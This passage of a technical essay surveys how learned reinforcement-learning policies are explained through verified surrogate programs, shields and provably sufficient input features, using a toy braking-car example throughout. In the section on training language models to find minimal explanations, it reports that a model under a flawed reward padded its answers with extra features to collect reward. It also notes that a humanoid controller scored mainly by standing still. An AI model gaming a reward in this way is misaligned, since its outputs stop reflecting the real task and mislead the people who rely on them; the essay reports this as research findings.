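# Short Programs as Provable Explanations of Learned Policies

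## Policies, programs and kinds of guarantee

A policy is a function that takes the state an agent observes and returns the action the agent takes. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward each time, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes a deterministic policy as π(s) = a, one action for each state, and a stochastic policy as π(a|s), a probability for each action. When there are too many states to list, as in driving, the policy is usually a neural network. After training, the network is fixed and can be run on any state.

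The network is easy to run but hard to understand. It turns its input into an action by multiplying the input numbers by weights, adding up the products, passing the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeating this layer after layer. Any weight may contribute to any decision, and ordinary training does not push any single weight to represent something a person would name, such as "too close to the wall". *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) trained a driving network for a car-racing simulator with three layers of 600 units each, plus some smaller ones. Fully connecting two layers of that size takes 360,000 weights. A person could inspect them all and still not know why the car sped up on a given bend.

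Verma and colleagues also produced a three-line program for the accelerator, which uses two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. It then sets the accelerator from the reading's current distance from the target, that distance summed over the last few readings, and the rate of change. A person can work through this by hand and predict the next action, which is a large part of *interpretability*. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) defines the term as a human's ability to understand, explain and predict a policy's behaviour.

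The program may not explain the network, since the two drive differently. On the easier of two tracks, the network averaged 54 seconds a lap and the program a little under 62. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish transparency, where people inspect the model itself, from explainability, where another algorithm produces an account of the model. They warn that such accounts can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. A guarantee is meant to address these problems, and how far it does depends on what it guarantees.

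### Searching for programs and checking them

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that satisfies a specification. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in *Program Synthesis*, characterise a synthesiser by how users express their intent, the set of programs it searches, and the search technique. The specification can be a logical formula, a list of inputs with their outputs, or another program. For a learned policy, it is typically the network's own behaviour, recorded on as many states as the search can handle. Many programs can fit the same examples. Given the single pair "John Smith" and "Smith, J.", the spreadsheet tool FlashFill may have millions of programs to choose from, most of which do something the user didn't intend on other inputs.

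The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program length, so synthesisers often work within a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with only the operations that suit the task. Verma and colleagues allowed sensor readings, arithmetic, if-then-else and a standard type of feedback controller, and they added a template for how programs could combine these. Without the template, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race. However, the search is limited to behaviour that the DSL can express, so the best available program may only approximate the network.

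A verifier is software that settles a question about a whole set of inputs at once. Its basic query consists of a network N, a condition C on the input and a condition Q on the output, where Q usually describes something the designer does not want. The verifier looks for an input that meets C while the output meets Q:

$$\exists x:\; C(x) \wedge Q(N(x))$$

If an input satisfies C and the network's output for it satisfies Q, the verifier returns that input as a counterexample (*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, 2022). If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the unwanted behaviour cannot occur for any input that satisfies C. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a robot's controller, where C holds when there is an obstacle to the robot's right and Q holds when the network outputs "move right".

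Verifiers can also fail to reach an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives the scoring rules for the field's annual contest: a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. It also notes that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas a computer runs the network in rounded arithmetic, so the computed result may differ from the proved one when an input is very close to a decision boundary.

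### A car with sixty states

In a small example, a car has a whole-number speed v from 0 to 5 and a whole-number distance d to an obstacle from 0 to 9, which makes 60 states. The network N is a single artificial neuron that brakes when a weighted sum, 2v − d, is at least a threshold of 4. This rule is readable only because N has one neuron rather than a thousand. The surrogate program P, built to imitate N, brakes when v is at least 3 and d is at most 4.

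| Speed v | N brakes when | P brakes when | They disagree at (v, d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | never | never | – |
| 2 | d = 0 | never | (2,0) |
| 3 | d ≤ 2 | d ≤ 4 | (3,3), (3,4) |
| 4 | d ≤ 4 | d ≤ 4 | – |
| 5 | d ≤ 6 | d ≤ 4 | (5,5), (5,6) |

N and P agree on 55 of the 60 states, or 91.7%. The five disagreements differ in seriousness. At speed 3, the program brakes earlier than the network, which loses a little time. At speed 5, the network brakes with five or six units of road left, but the program does not.

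Suppose the car never reaches those five states. Comparing N with P on states recorded from its journeys will then give a fidelity, or rate of agreement, of 100%.

### Five claims that all get called guarantees

The 100% figure is an instance of *agreement on sampled states*. With S for the finite list of states that somebody tested, perfect agreement is the claim

$$\forall s \in S:\; P(s) = N(s)$$

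and partial agreement is the share of S on which the equation holds. Comparing outputs in this way is a common method of scoring surrogates, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations. Verma and colleagues built their search on a relative of it, the summed difference between the program's actions and the network's over a set of recorded driving histories. Conventions vary enough to trip up a reader: *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average loss, so that a lower fidelity is better. Whatever the convention, the quantifier stops at the edge of S. Calling the result a guarantee is generous, because it is a measurement.

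A *statistical guarantee* reaches past the tested states, on the condition that the tester drew them independently from some distribution μ. It bounds how often the program and the network disagree on further draws from μ:

$$\Pr_{S \sim \mu^n}\Big[\Pr_{s \sim \mu}\big[P(s) \neq N(s)\big] \le \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is the rate of disagreement, and the outer one accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample. This form of guarantee comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, a PAC learning method must succeed for every distribution μ. But the bound for any one program applies only to the μ from which its sample was drawn.

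*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) proves a bound of this type for small automata that imitate a black-box model of sequences, not a policy. For 95% confidence and a slack of five percentage points, its formula requires 600 samples. If the automaton and the model disagree on at most 30 of them, then with 95% confidence the true rate of agreement is at least 90%. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies the same framework to decision trees that imitate language-model classifiers.

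For the toy car, 30 uniform draws from the 60 states would miss all five disagreements about 7% of the time. A tester with such a sample could state, at 95% confidence, that N and P disagree on at most 9.5% of states. The true figure is 8.3%, so the statement would be correct even though the tester had seen none of the disagreements. If μ comes from driving that never reaches the five states, the bound holds even with ε = 0.

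A *universal guarantee* removes the chance element:

$$\forall s \in D:\; P(s) = N(s)$$

D is the declared domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. To check the claim, we give the verifier "s lies in D" as the condition C and "the two outputs differ" as the condition Q. If D contains all 60 states, the query returns (2,0) or another of the five states where the outputs differ, so the claim is false. If D contains only the 18 states with d of at least 7, the claim is true but nearly useless, because neither N nor P ever brakes in those states.

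The domain is therefore part of the claim, as Somani (2026) states explicitly in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. The main proof in that work covers 1,280 listed prompts, on which a component of a language model chooses the right closing quotation mark, and it applies to a modified model, not the original. At the other extreme, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls agreement on every possible input "very strong" and highly unlikely in practice, because two image classifiers would have to agree even on meaningless noise. The book suggests requiring agreement only near a set of real images.

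With a *bound on lost reward* the subject changes from the actions to their consequences. Write J(π) for the return of a policy π: its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, rewrites trained networks as short programs in the logic language Prolog. For a network that always takes its top-ranked action, the paper proves that

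$$\forall P:\; J(N) - J(P) \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_N}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where P ranges over deterministic programs, R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring, and ε_N is the rate of disagreement over the states that N visits, with earlier visits counting for more. The factor 2R_max/(1 − γ) is the most that one deviation can cost, and the second 1/(1 − γ) allows for deviations that pile up over time.

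These factors make the bound loose. At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 20,000 R_max times ε_N, but the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 R_max, so the bound is uninformative once disagreement reaches 1%. If driving visited the toy car's 60 states equally often, the bound for its 8.3% disagreement would be a loss of at most 1,667 R_max. Garrido-Merchán obtains a usable bound by weighting each disagreement by the value of that action in that state, instead of assuming the worst case every time. On a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, this refinement tightened the bound by a median factor of about 13,700. It requires an exact model of the environment and a list of every reachable state, which neither a racing simulator nor a real road provides.

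A policy's reward can also differ sharply from what its agreement with the best policy suggests. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) constructs a task in which one policy copies the best policy in every state but one and earns nothing, while another differs from the best policy almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. In the milder case of the toy car, if driving under N never reaches the five states, ε_N is zero and replacing N with P loses no reward, even though the universal guarantee over the 60 states is false.

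That leaves the *safety proof about the program alone*:

$$\forall s \in D:\; \mathrm{Safe}(s, P(s))$$

N does not occur in this formula. P satisfies the rule "brake whenever v is at least 3 and d is at most 4" by construction, but N violates it at (3,3) and (3,4). N satisfies the rule "at speed 5, brake whenever d is at most 6", but P violates it. Verma and colleagues proved a property of this type for their accelerator program: if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

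Proving claims about whole journeys also requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, and a second quantifier over time steps. Bastani and colleagues had such a model for a toy version of the video game Pong. They extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes from a network and tried to prove that the tree never loses. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and misses it. The original network did not have this flaw, but they could not tell whether it had others. Extending a conclusion about P to N requires a further argument, a step called transfer.

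Researchers who want to explain a network fall into roughly four camps, which differ in which of these claims they pursue and about which object. Some fit a short program to the policy and run it in the policy's place, so the program people read is the one that acts. Others keep the network and prove which features of an input, held at their present values, force its decision. Such a set of features is called an abductive explanation. A third group tries to recover the program that the network's weights already carry out. The fourth does without proof and holds that testing and use can show an explanation to be worthwhile.

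## Fitting a program to the policy and running the program instead

Differences between a program and the network it imitates matter only while the network is in control. If the maker of the toy car installs P and deletes N, a proof that P satisfies a safety rule applies directly to the car, even if N violates that rule. Anyone who reads P is also reading the code that controls the car.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the general argument for this choice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If an explanation agreed with the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. If it agrees on fewer, it is wrong somewhere, and its readers usually can't tell where. This is true of P as an explanation of N, since nothing in P marks the five states where it misdescribes N. Rudin wrote about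 models that predict or classify, in fields such as criminal justice, and not about policies. She also argued that people overestimate how much accuracy they lose by using an interpretable model, at least when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. The first experiments with policies, from 2018 and 2019, gave mixed results on this question.

### A network to guide the search

Verma and colleagues wanted the program with the highest reward among those their template allowed. Searching for it directly is hard because a small edit to a program can change its total reward unpredictably. They found it easier to search for a program that acts much like a good driver, so they trained a network first and used it as the guide. They called the method neurally directed program search.

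The network drives one lap while the algorithm records the sensor readings and the actions. The algorithm then builds a pool of programs that behave similarly to the network, tries them on the track and keeps the one that earns the most reward. In each round after that, the current program drives a lap, and the algorithm runs the network on every observation from the lap and adds the network's actions to the records. It lists templates that differ slightly from the current program, shorter ones first, fits their numerical constants, and switches to the program whose actions are closest to the network's over all the records. It stops when a round doesn't increase the reward.

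Letting the program drive was essential. A program that steers slightly wrong soon reaches states that the network never visited, such as heading for a wall, and records of the network's own laps give no guidance there. Without records of the program's own driving, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish a race on either of two tracks. A search that did not use the network found a program only for the easier track, and that program took 2 minutes 7 seconds a lap, more than twice the network's time.

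On the harder track, replacing the network with the program increased the lap time from 1:50 to 2:39, or by 45%, compared with 13% on the easier track. But the program steered much more smoothly. Verma and colleagues also ran both on four tracks that neither had seen in training, and the program finished all four while the network crashed on every one. In another test, they randomly blocked, half of the time, the two sensors that the program depends on. On the easier track, the program then drove 1,976 metres before crashing, and the network drove 21. Each network had trained on a single track with working sensors, so these results may reflect that training more than networks in general.

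Besides the smoothness property, Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. They conceded that this bound is of little use because the simulator clips the command to a narrower range. Neither property implies that the car stays on the road. To prove that, they would have needed a model of how the car moves.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

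A search that minimises the distance between actions treats braking too early the same as failing to brake. VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues, takes into account how serious each mistake is. It produces decision trees, which are programs that choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. VIPER collects its data like DAgger, an imitation-learning method from 2011 that also inspired Verma and colleagues. The network supplies the first batch of states and actions. Each new tree then acts in the environment, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached, and the next tree learns from all the data so far.

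What VIPER adds is a weight for each state. Many training algorithms produce an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and the network chooses every action after that. Let V(s) be the corresponding total when the network chooses the first action as well. The weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

or the loss from taking the worst available action in s. If all actions lead to much the same reward, the weight is close to zero. Before it trains each tree, VIPER redraws the data so that states appear in proportion to their weights. A standard tree-learning algorithm then spends its branches where mistakes are expensive.

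For a related method, Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues proved a bound on lost reward. In a task of T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the programs that the method produces satisfies

$$J(N) - J(P) \le T\,\varepsilon_w + \tilde{O}(1)$$

provided the method runs for enough rounds, a number that grows at least with the square of T. Here ε_w is the smallest average weighted error that any program in the chosen class achieves on the training states, and the last term is a remainder that grows at most logarithmically. The equivalent bound for DAgger uses the unweighted error and multiplies it by u, the most that a single wrong action can cost. When a robot has to balance a pole, one wrong action can forfeit all later reward, so u grows with T and the whole bound with T². Garrido-Merchán's worst-case bound is loose for the same reason. With the weights, the bound stays proportional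 to T as long as the program acts correctly in the critical states.

This theorem does not cover decision trees. Its proof requires an error measure that is convex in the program's parameters, roughly one with no false minima where the search could get stuck, and trees have no such measure. VIPER resamples the data as a heuristic substitute, so the evidence for the trees comes from experiments.

In those experiments, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score on the Atari game Pong, whereas plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a tree with three nodes earned full reward, and a solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. That tree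 had 9,757 nodes, so nobody is going to read it, even if tests show that short programs are readable.

Bastani and colleagues also used the counterexample in the simplified Pong game to repair the tree. They found the region of states where the tree chose badly, added one test at the top to choose a safer action there, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

For the pole-balancing cart, they dropped the network altogether. They wanted to prove stability, which means the system settles at its goal, but neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. So they fitted a new tree to a conventional controller from control theory and proved that this tree was stable within a small region around the goal. The new tree doesn't explain the network, because it wasn't fitted to it, but using it makes sense if the aim is a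 controller that people can trust.

### Letting counterexamples drive the search

In the Pong case, people used the counterexample to work out a repair. Counterexample-guided synthesis automates this process. A synthesiser proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far, a verifier checks it over the whole declared domain, and any counterexample is added to the examples for the next round.

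Suppose the toy car's DSL has two forms of rule, with whole numbers a and b. The synthesiser first tries "brake if v is at least a and d is at most b", and then "brake if d is at most av − b", starting with small values of a. It begins with four of N's decisions. N brakes at (4,4) and (3,0), but not at (4,5) or (2,4). P is the only rule of the first form that fits all four.

The verifier searches the 60 states for one where P and N differ, and returns (2,0), where N brakes and P does not. This fifth example rules out every rule of the first form, because any that brakes at both (2,0) and (4,4) must also brake at (2,4). Two rules of the second form fit the five examples, and the synthesiser proposes the one with the smaller a, "brake if d is at most v". The verifier returns (0,0), where this rule brakes a stationary car and N does not. The only remaining rule is "brake if d is at most 2v −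 4", and the verifier proves that it agrees with N on all 60 states.

The synthesiser used only six of N's decisions, and the verifier covered the other 54 states. The second proposal differed from N on seven states, compared with five for P, so fidelity can fall before it improves. If the DSL had allowed only the first form of rule, the loop would have ended after one counterexample without producing a program.

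The specification in this example was agreement with N. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) required safety instead, and used closeness to the network only to guide the search. Its main example is a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. The pendulum's state is its angle η and angular velocity ω, and the first program the search found sets the motor's push to −12.05η − 5.87ω, which opposes both the lean and the movement.

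To prove that the pendulum never falls, however long it runs, they looked for an inductive invariant: a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the program never leaves. They described the set with a polynomial E that must satisfy three conditions:

$$E(s) > 0 \;\text{ for every unsafe } s$$
$$E(s) \le 0 \;\text{ for every starting } s$$
$$E(s') \le E(s) \;\text{ whenever the program takes } s \text{ to } s'$$

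E is positive in every unsafe state. On any run, it starts at zero or below and never rises, so the system can't reach an unsafe state. A solver searches for coefficients that give E these properties.

Often the solver finds no invariant that covers all the starting states. The algorithm then picks a starting state without a proof as the counterexample, and shrinks the region around it until it finds a program and an invariant for that region. It repeats this until the invariants together cover every starting state, then joins the programs with if-then-else. The loop is not guaranteed to end, although it did on all 15 benchmarks. For a pendulum that may lean no more than 23 degrees, it produced three branches. The actions are simple weighted sums of η and ω, but the condition on the first branch is a polynomial with 13 terms, including 17,533η⁴, and a reader can learn very little from it.

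Zhu and colleagues did not discard the network. Because the safety proof covers only the program, they used the program as a *shield*. At each step, the shield uses the model of the environment to predict where the network's action would lead. If the next state lies inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead; otherwise, the program chooses the action. They ran each benchmark 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The unshielded network broke the safety rule in eight of the 15, and the shield prevented every violation. Six of the eight show the range of results:

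| Benchmark | Violations by the network alone | Interventions in 5 million steps | Extra running time | Steps to settle: shielded network | Steps to settle: program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
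| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The last two columns show why they kept the network. On every benchmark, the program alone took longer to bring the system to a steady state, sometimes more than twice as long. The shield therefore secures the guarantee with little loss of performance, but gives up most of the explanation. Even on the oscillator, the network makes 98% of the decisions, which the program does not explain.

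The guarantee also depends on the model of each system. Zhu and colleagues described each system with differential equations, advanced it in time steps of a hundredth of a second, and replaced some expressions with polynomial approximations. If a real pendulum departs from these equations by more than the disturbance they allowed for, the proof doesn't cover it.

### Programs for short stretches of behaviour

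The programs so far must handle a whole task. In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) instead looked for programs that each reproduce every action in one stretch of a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions from a single run). They trained agents on a maze and on miniature versions of two Atari games, then cut the agents' trajectories into stretches, at first three steps long. Whenever their system could reproduce at least 10% of the stretches, it moved on to longer ones. As it went, it added pieces of code that recurred across the successful programs to the DSL as new functions.

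Such a program can be traced as it runs. For one 24-step stretch of the maze, highlighting the grid cells that the program checked before each action shows that it turned left after checking a particular cell for a wall. The longest stretches that programs could reproduce were about 50 steps, whereas full trajectories run to as many as 1,000.

They warn that such explanations can be wrong. For instance, the toy car might pass through three consecutive states at speed 5, with d at 9, 8 and 7, and N might not brake in any of them. "Never brake" reproduces this stretch perfectly, but so do "brake if d is at most 4" and any number of other rules, most of them false accounts of N. A longer stretch eliminates more of the false rules, so Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024) focused on length in *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*. Their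 method keeps a population of programs, mutates and recombines them, and carries the population over when the stretches get longer, whereas earlier methods started afresh. In the maze, it reproduced stretches twice as long as the best earlier method could, and working through the shorter lengths took 14 minutes instead of at least 208.

These programs offer much less than the ones that replace a network. Nobody can run the agent on a program that fits only 50 steps, so the argument that the program is the system doesn't apply. The program is guaranteed to match the policy only on the short run of consecutive states it was fitted to.

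### Programs without a network

Even if only the program will run in the end, training a network first can make the program easier to find. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues tried to learn a simple linear rule for the pendulum directly from reward, with a tight limit on the motor's push, and failed despite much tuning. When they used a network as a guide, they quickly found a linear rule that kept within the limit. The slow lap times that Verma and colleagues got without a network also suggest that a network helps.

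By 2026 this answer had weakened. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) learn programs for factory scheduling, where each job consists of operations on particular machines and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. At each decision, the program picks one of five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "take the job with the most work remaining". Their method, ProRL, uses no neural network. It changes the program's structure at random, tunes its numbers by running schedules, and keeps the best result. On eight public benchmarks, it outperformed the individual rules and neural schedulers, and on large problems it came close to or beat an exact solver given an hour per problem.

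Their published example has three branches. The first condition is

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

where AM, for instance, is the share of machines that are free and LD measures how evenly the machines are loaded. This is a weighted sum compared with a threshold, exactly what the toy car's neuron computes. The five inputs have names, which helps a great deal, but a scheduler who wants to know why the program switched rules still has to weigh five terms against one another.

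*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the policy as a Python program. The model is given a description of the inputs and available actions, but not of how the game works. After each episode, it revises the program using the record of play and the score. After 20 episodes, the researchers keep the best version. In one run of Pong, an early program steered the paddle towards the ball's current position, always arrived late and lost by 8 points. The next version, reached after about 25,000 steps of play, aimed at where the ball would be five ticks later and won by 18. A standard network-training method needed 20 million steps to do better at Pong. With that much training, it did better than the programs on three of six Atari games and worse on the other three.

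The language model does not improve the program steadily. In 72% of the Atari episodes, the program scored below the best one already found in that run. But once the search is over, the final program chooses actions without the language model, taking 11 microseconds for each, compared with 76 for the network.

Parts of these controllers are still hard to read. For simulated robots, the language model writes only a list of quantities to compute, such as the tilt of the body, and a numerical search fits the table of weights that converts them into motor commands. The half-cheetah controller built this way ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, earned a return of 473 mostly for staying upright and ended up 44 centimetres behind where it started. A reader who saw the program and its score but not the distance covered could think the humanoid had made some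 progress at walking.

With no network to imitate, questions of fidelity and transfer do not arise. The program still has to be understood and checked like any other software. Ahmed and colleagues report scores and survival times, which do not prove that the program behaves well in states that nobody tested. Unrestricted Python is also harder to verify than the small languages used in the earlier work.

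The program may also still depend on a network for its inputs. In Ahmed and colleagues' Atari work, separate software finds the objects on the screen and gives the programs a list of their positions and velocities. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree reads the positions of the ball and paddle, not pixels, and Verma and colleagues left visual input to future work. In a robot with a camera, a trained network would probably produce the positions, and a proof about the program would hold only when those positions were correct.

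### Is a replacement an explanation?

Someone who asked why the network sped up on a certain bend can object that none of this answers the question, because the program explains only its own behavior. On the harder racetrack the network was far quicker than the program, so the program lacks whatever made the network quick.

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) gives this objection some experimental support. Its method imitated a network that swings a pendulum upright, and after four rounds it had found a one-line program that could also do this. By round 56 the program resembled the network more closely, but it had grown to 121 tokens and earned only slightly more reward. The one-line program is good enough for controlling the pendulum, but anyone who wants to know what the network does has to prefer the later program, which is much harder to read.

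Those who favour replacement mostly accept that the program replaces the network rather than explaining it, but they don't see this as a fault. Verma and colleagues state outright that they are replacing the network with source code. In their view, people ask for explanations of a network so that they can understand and check its important decisions before it makes them. Running a readable program instead meets that need better than any explanation of the network could, because the explanation might be wrong. The network helped to produce the program, but how it made decisions no longer matters once the program has replaced it.

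This reply is convincing for tasks where a good program exists, and the number of such tasks is growing. It is weaker where the program performs much worse than the network, as on the harder racetrack, because an operator may reasonably keep the network and look for another way to check it. The reply also doesn't help explain what a network has already done. If a car crashed last week while a neural network was driving it, installing a readable program today may prevent the next crash, but investigators will still want to know why the network failed to brake.

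## Proving which inputs force the network's decision

The investigators of last week's crash need an explanation of the network that was driving. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Guy Katz, Shahaf Bassan and other computer scientists explain networks without building a surrogate program. They take one input and the network's decision, and use a verifier to prove which parts of the input were enough to force that decision. The proof is about the network itself, so the investigators don't have to show that what is true of a surrogate is also true of the network.

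Suppose N, the toy car's network, was driving at speed v = 1 with d = 3 units of road left, and kept going. N brakes when 2v − d is at least 4, but at speed 1 that value is never more than 2. The speed alone therefore forced the decision, and N would have kept going at any distance from 0 to 9. The investigators then know which input forced the decision, but not how the network computed it.

In general, let s be the state and F its set of features, here v and d. A subset X of F is *sufficient* if fixing those features at their values in s forces the decision across the declared domain D:

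$$\forall x \in D:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = s_i\Big) \rightarrow N(x) = N(s)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. Some authors call it a sufficient reason or a prime implicant explanation. A contrastive explanation answers the opposite question, what would have to change for the network to decide differently. It is a set Y that satisfies

$$\exists x \in D:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = s_i\Big) \wedge N(x) \neq N(s)$$

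and has no smaller subset that does. Most of this research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, but the definitions also fit a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. For a steering angle, which can take any value, somebody would first have to say how large a change counts as a different action.

| State (v, d) | N's decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
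|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | keep going | {v} | {v} |
| (0,9) | keep going | {v} and {d} | {v, d} |
| (5,1) | brake | {v, d} | {v} and {d} |

At (0,9) the car is stationary and far from the obstacle, and either fact alone forces N to keep going. A decision can therefore have more than one explanation, and a person who sees only one has a true but partial answer. At (5,1) it takes both features to force N to brake, because N keeps going at speed 5 if the obstacle is 7 units away, and at distance 1 if the speed is 2.

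A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the features it lists would change the decision. At (5,1), increasing the distance can stop N from braking, but only if it reaches 7. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger version for classifiers. It gives the new values, lists any old values that must stay the same, and guarantees a different decision whatever values the remaining features take. Changing d to 7 qualifies whatever the value of v, because N then keeps going at every speed. Changing v to 2 qualifies only if d stays at 1, because N brakes at (2,0). To find such an explanation, they take an altered input that leads to a different decision and compute an abductive explanation of the new decision.

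### One query per feature

The deletion algorithm finds an abductive explanation by fixing every feature, which trivially forces the decision, and then trying to free them one at a time. For each feature, it queries the verifier for an input that matches s on the features still fixed but gets a different decision. The feature stays free if the verifier proves that no such input exists, and is fixed again if the verifier finds one. After one query per feature, the features still fixed are an abductive explanation. None of them can be dropped, because each was needed even when all the others in the explanation, and possibly more, were fixed.

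At (0,9), suppose the algorithm tries freeing v first. No state with d = 9 makes N brake, so v stays free. With d free as well, the verifier can return any state where N brakes, such as (5,1), so the algorithm fixes d again and ends with {d}. If it had tried freeing d first, it would have ended with {v}. When the verifier cannot settle a query, the algorithm can keep the feature fixed. The result is still sufficient but may include an unnecessary feature.

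The order in which inputs are freed can also affect the length of the explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, the first two together force the decision, and so does the third alone. An algorithm that frees the third input first returns the other two. This explanation is *minimal*, because neither input can be removed, but it is not *minimum*, because the third input alone is a shorter explanation. The number of queries needed to find a minimum explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

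Contrastive explanations can reduce that work. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could alter the decision while the abductive features, which force that decision, stayed fixed. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) builds on earlier work on diagnosing faults to prove a stronger result, that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal *hitting sets* of the contrastive ones. These are the sets that contain at least one feature from each contrastive explanation and no unnecessary features. The same holds with the two kinds exchanged, as the table shows. At (5,1), a set that hits both {v} and {d} must contain both features, and at (0,9), either feature is enough to hit {v, d}.

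A program that has collected all the contrastive explanations can therefore find a minimum abductive explanation by computing their smallest hitting set, without querying the network again. This often saves time, because small changes to an input tend to alter a network's decision and short contrastive explanations are easy to find. By the same duality, a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). The distance appears in neither kind at (1,3), so it is irrelevant to the decision there.

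Each query can still be slow. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, note that checking whether a set of features is sufficient is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. When there are many features and the explanations are short, a binary search that frees features in batches needs fewer queries. If the largest explanation contains k of the m features, the search needs about k log m queries, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues.

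### Training a language model to search

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, tested whether language models can learn to find minimal sufficient reasons when the verifier never makes a mistake. The policy they used, GlassGate, is a hand-written program of nine rules, not a neural network. It allows or blocks requests from an AI agent, such as a request to send a file to an outside address. Each request has ten features, and only 124,416 requests are possible, so a computer can find every minimal reason for every decision.

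The language model gets one request and the decision, but not the rules. It has 30 turns to run the policy on altered requests or check whether a set of features is sufficient. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, gave an exact minimal reason for 58% of 120 requests. It often cited one feature too many. Adding an instruction to remove any feature whose removal kept the decision raised its score to 75%.

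Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm. The trained model was exact on 92% of 64 test requests. On three public policies it had not seen, 94% of its answers were still sufficient, but only 48% were minimal. It had learned to make ten checks, one for each GlassGate feature, and did so even on a policy with three features. Haiku, with the extra instruction, was exact on all 47 requests from the three public policies.

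They also tried reinforcement learning, starting from the small model after it had been trained on larger models' solutions. The first reward gave more weight to sufficiency than to exactness, and within 25 steps the model was padding its answers with extra features. Its share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33%, although the verifier was right every time. With a corrected reward, it scored 56% on the held-out requests, against 53% before training. A second run with the same reward fell to 6%.

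The deletion algorithm solves every GlassGate case with ten checks, so these models are no replacement for it. A trained model could help with a large neural network, where each check is slow, if it guessed well which features to free. The verifier could still check the final answer, so a bad guess would waste time but would not lead to a wrong answer being accepted. Arunkumar and colleagues did not test this.

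### From explanations to a program

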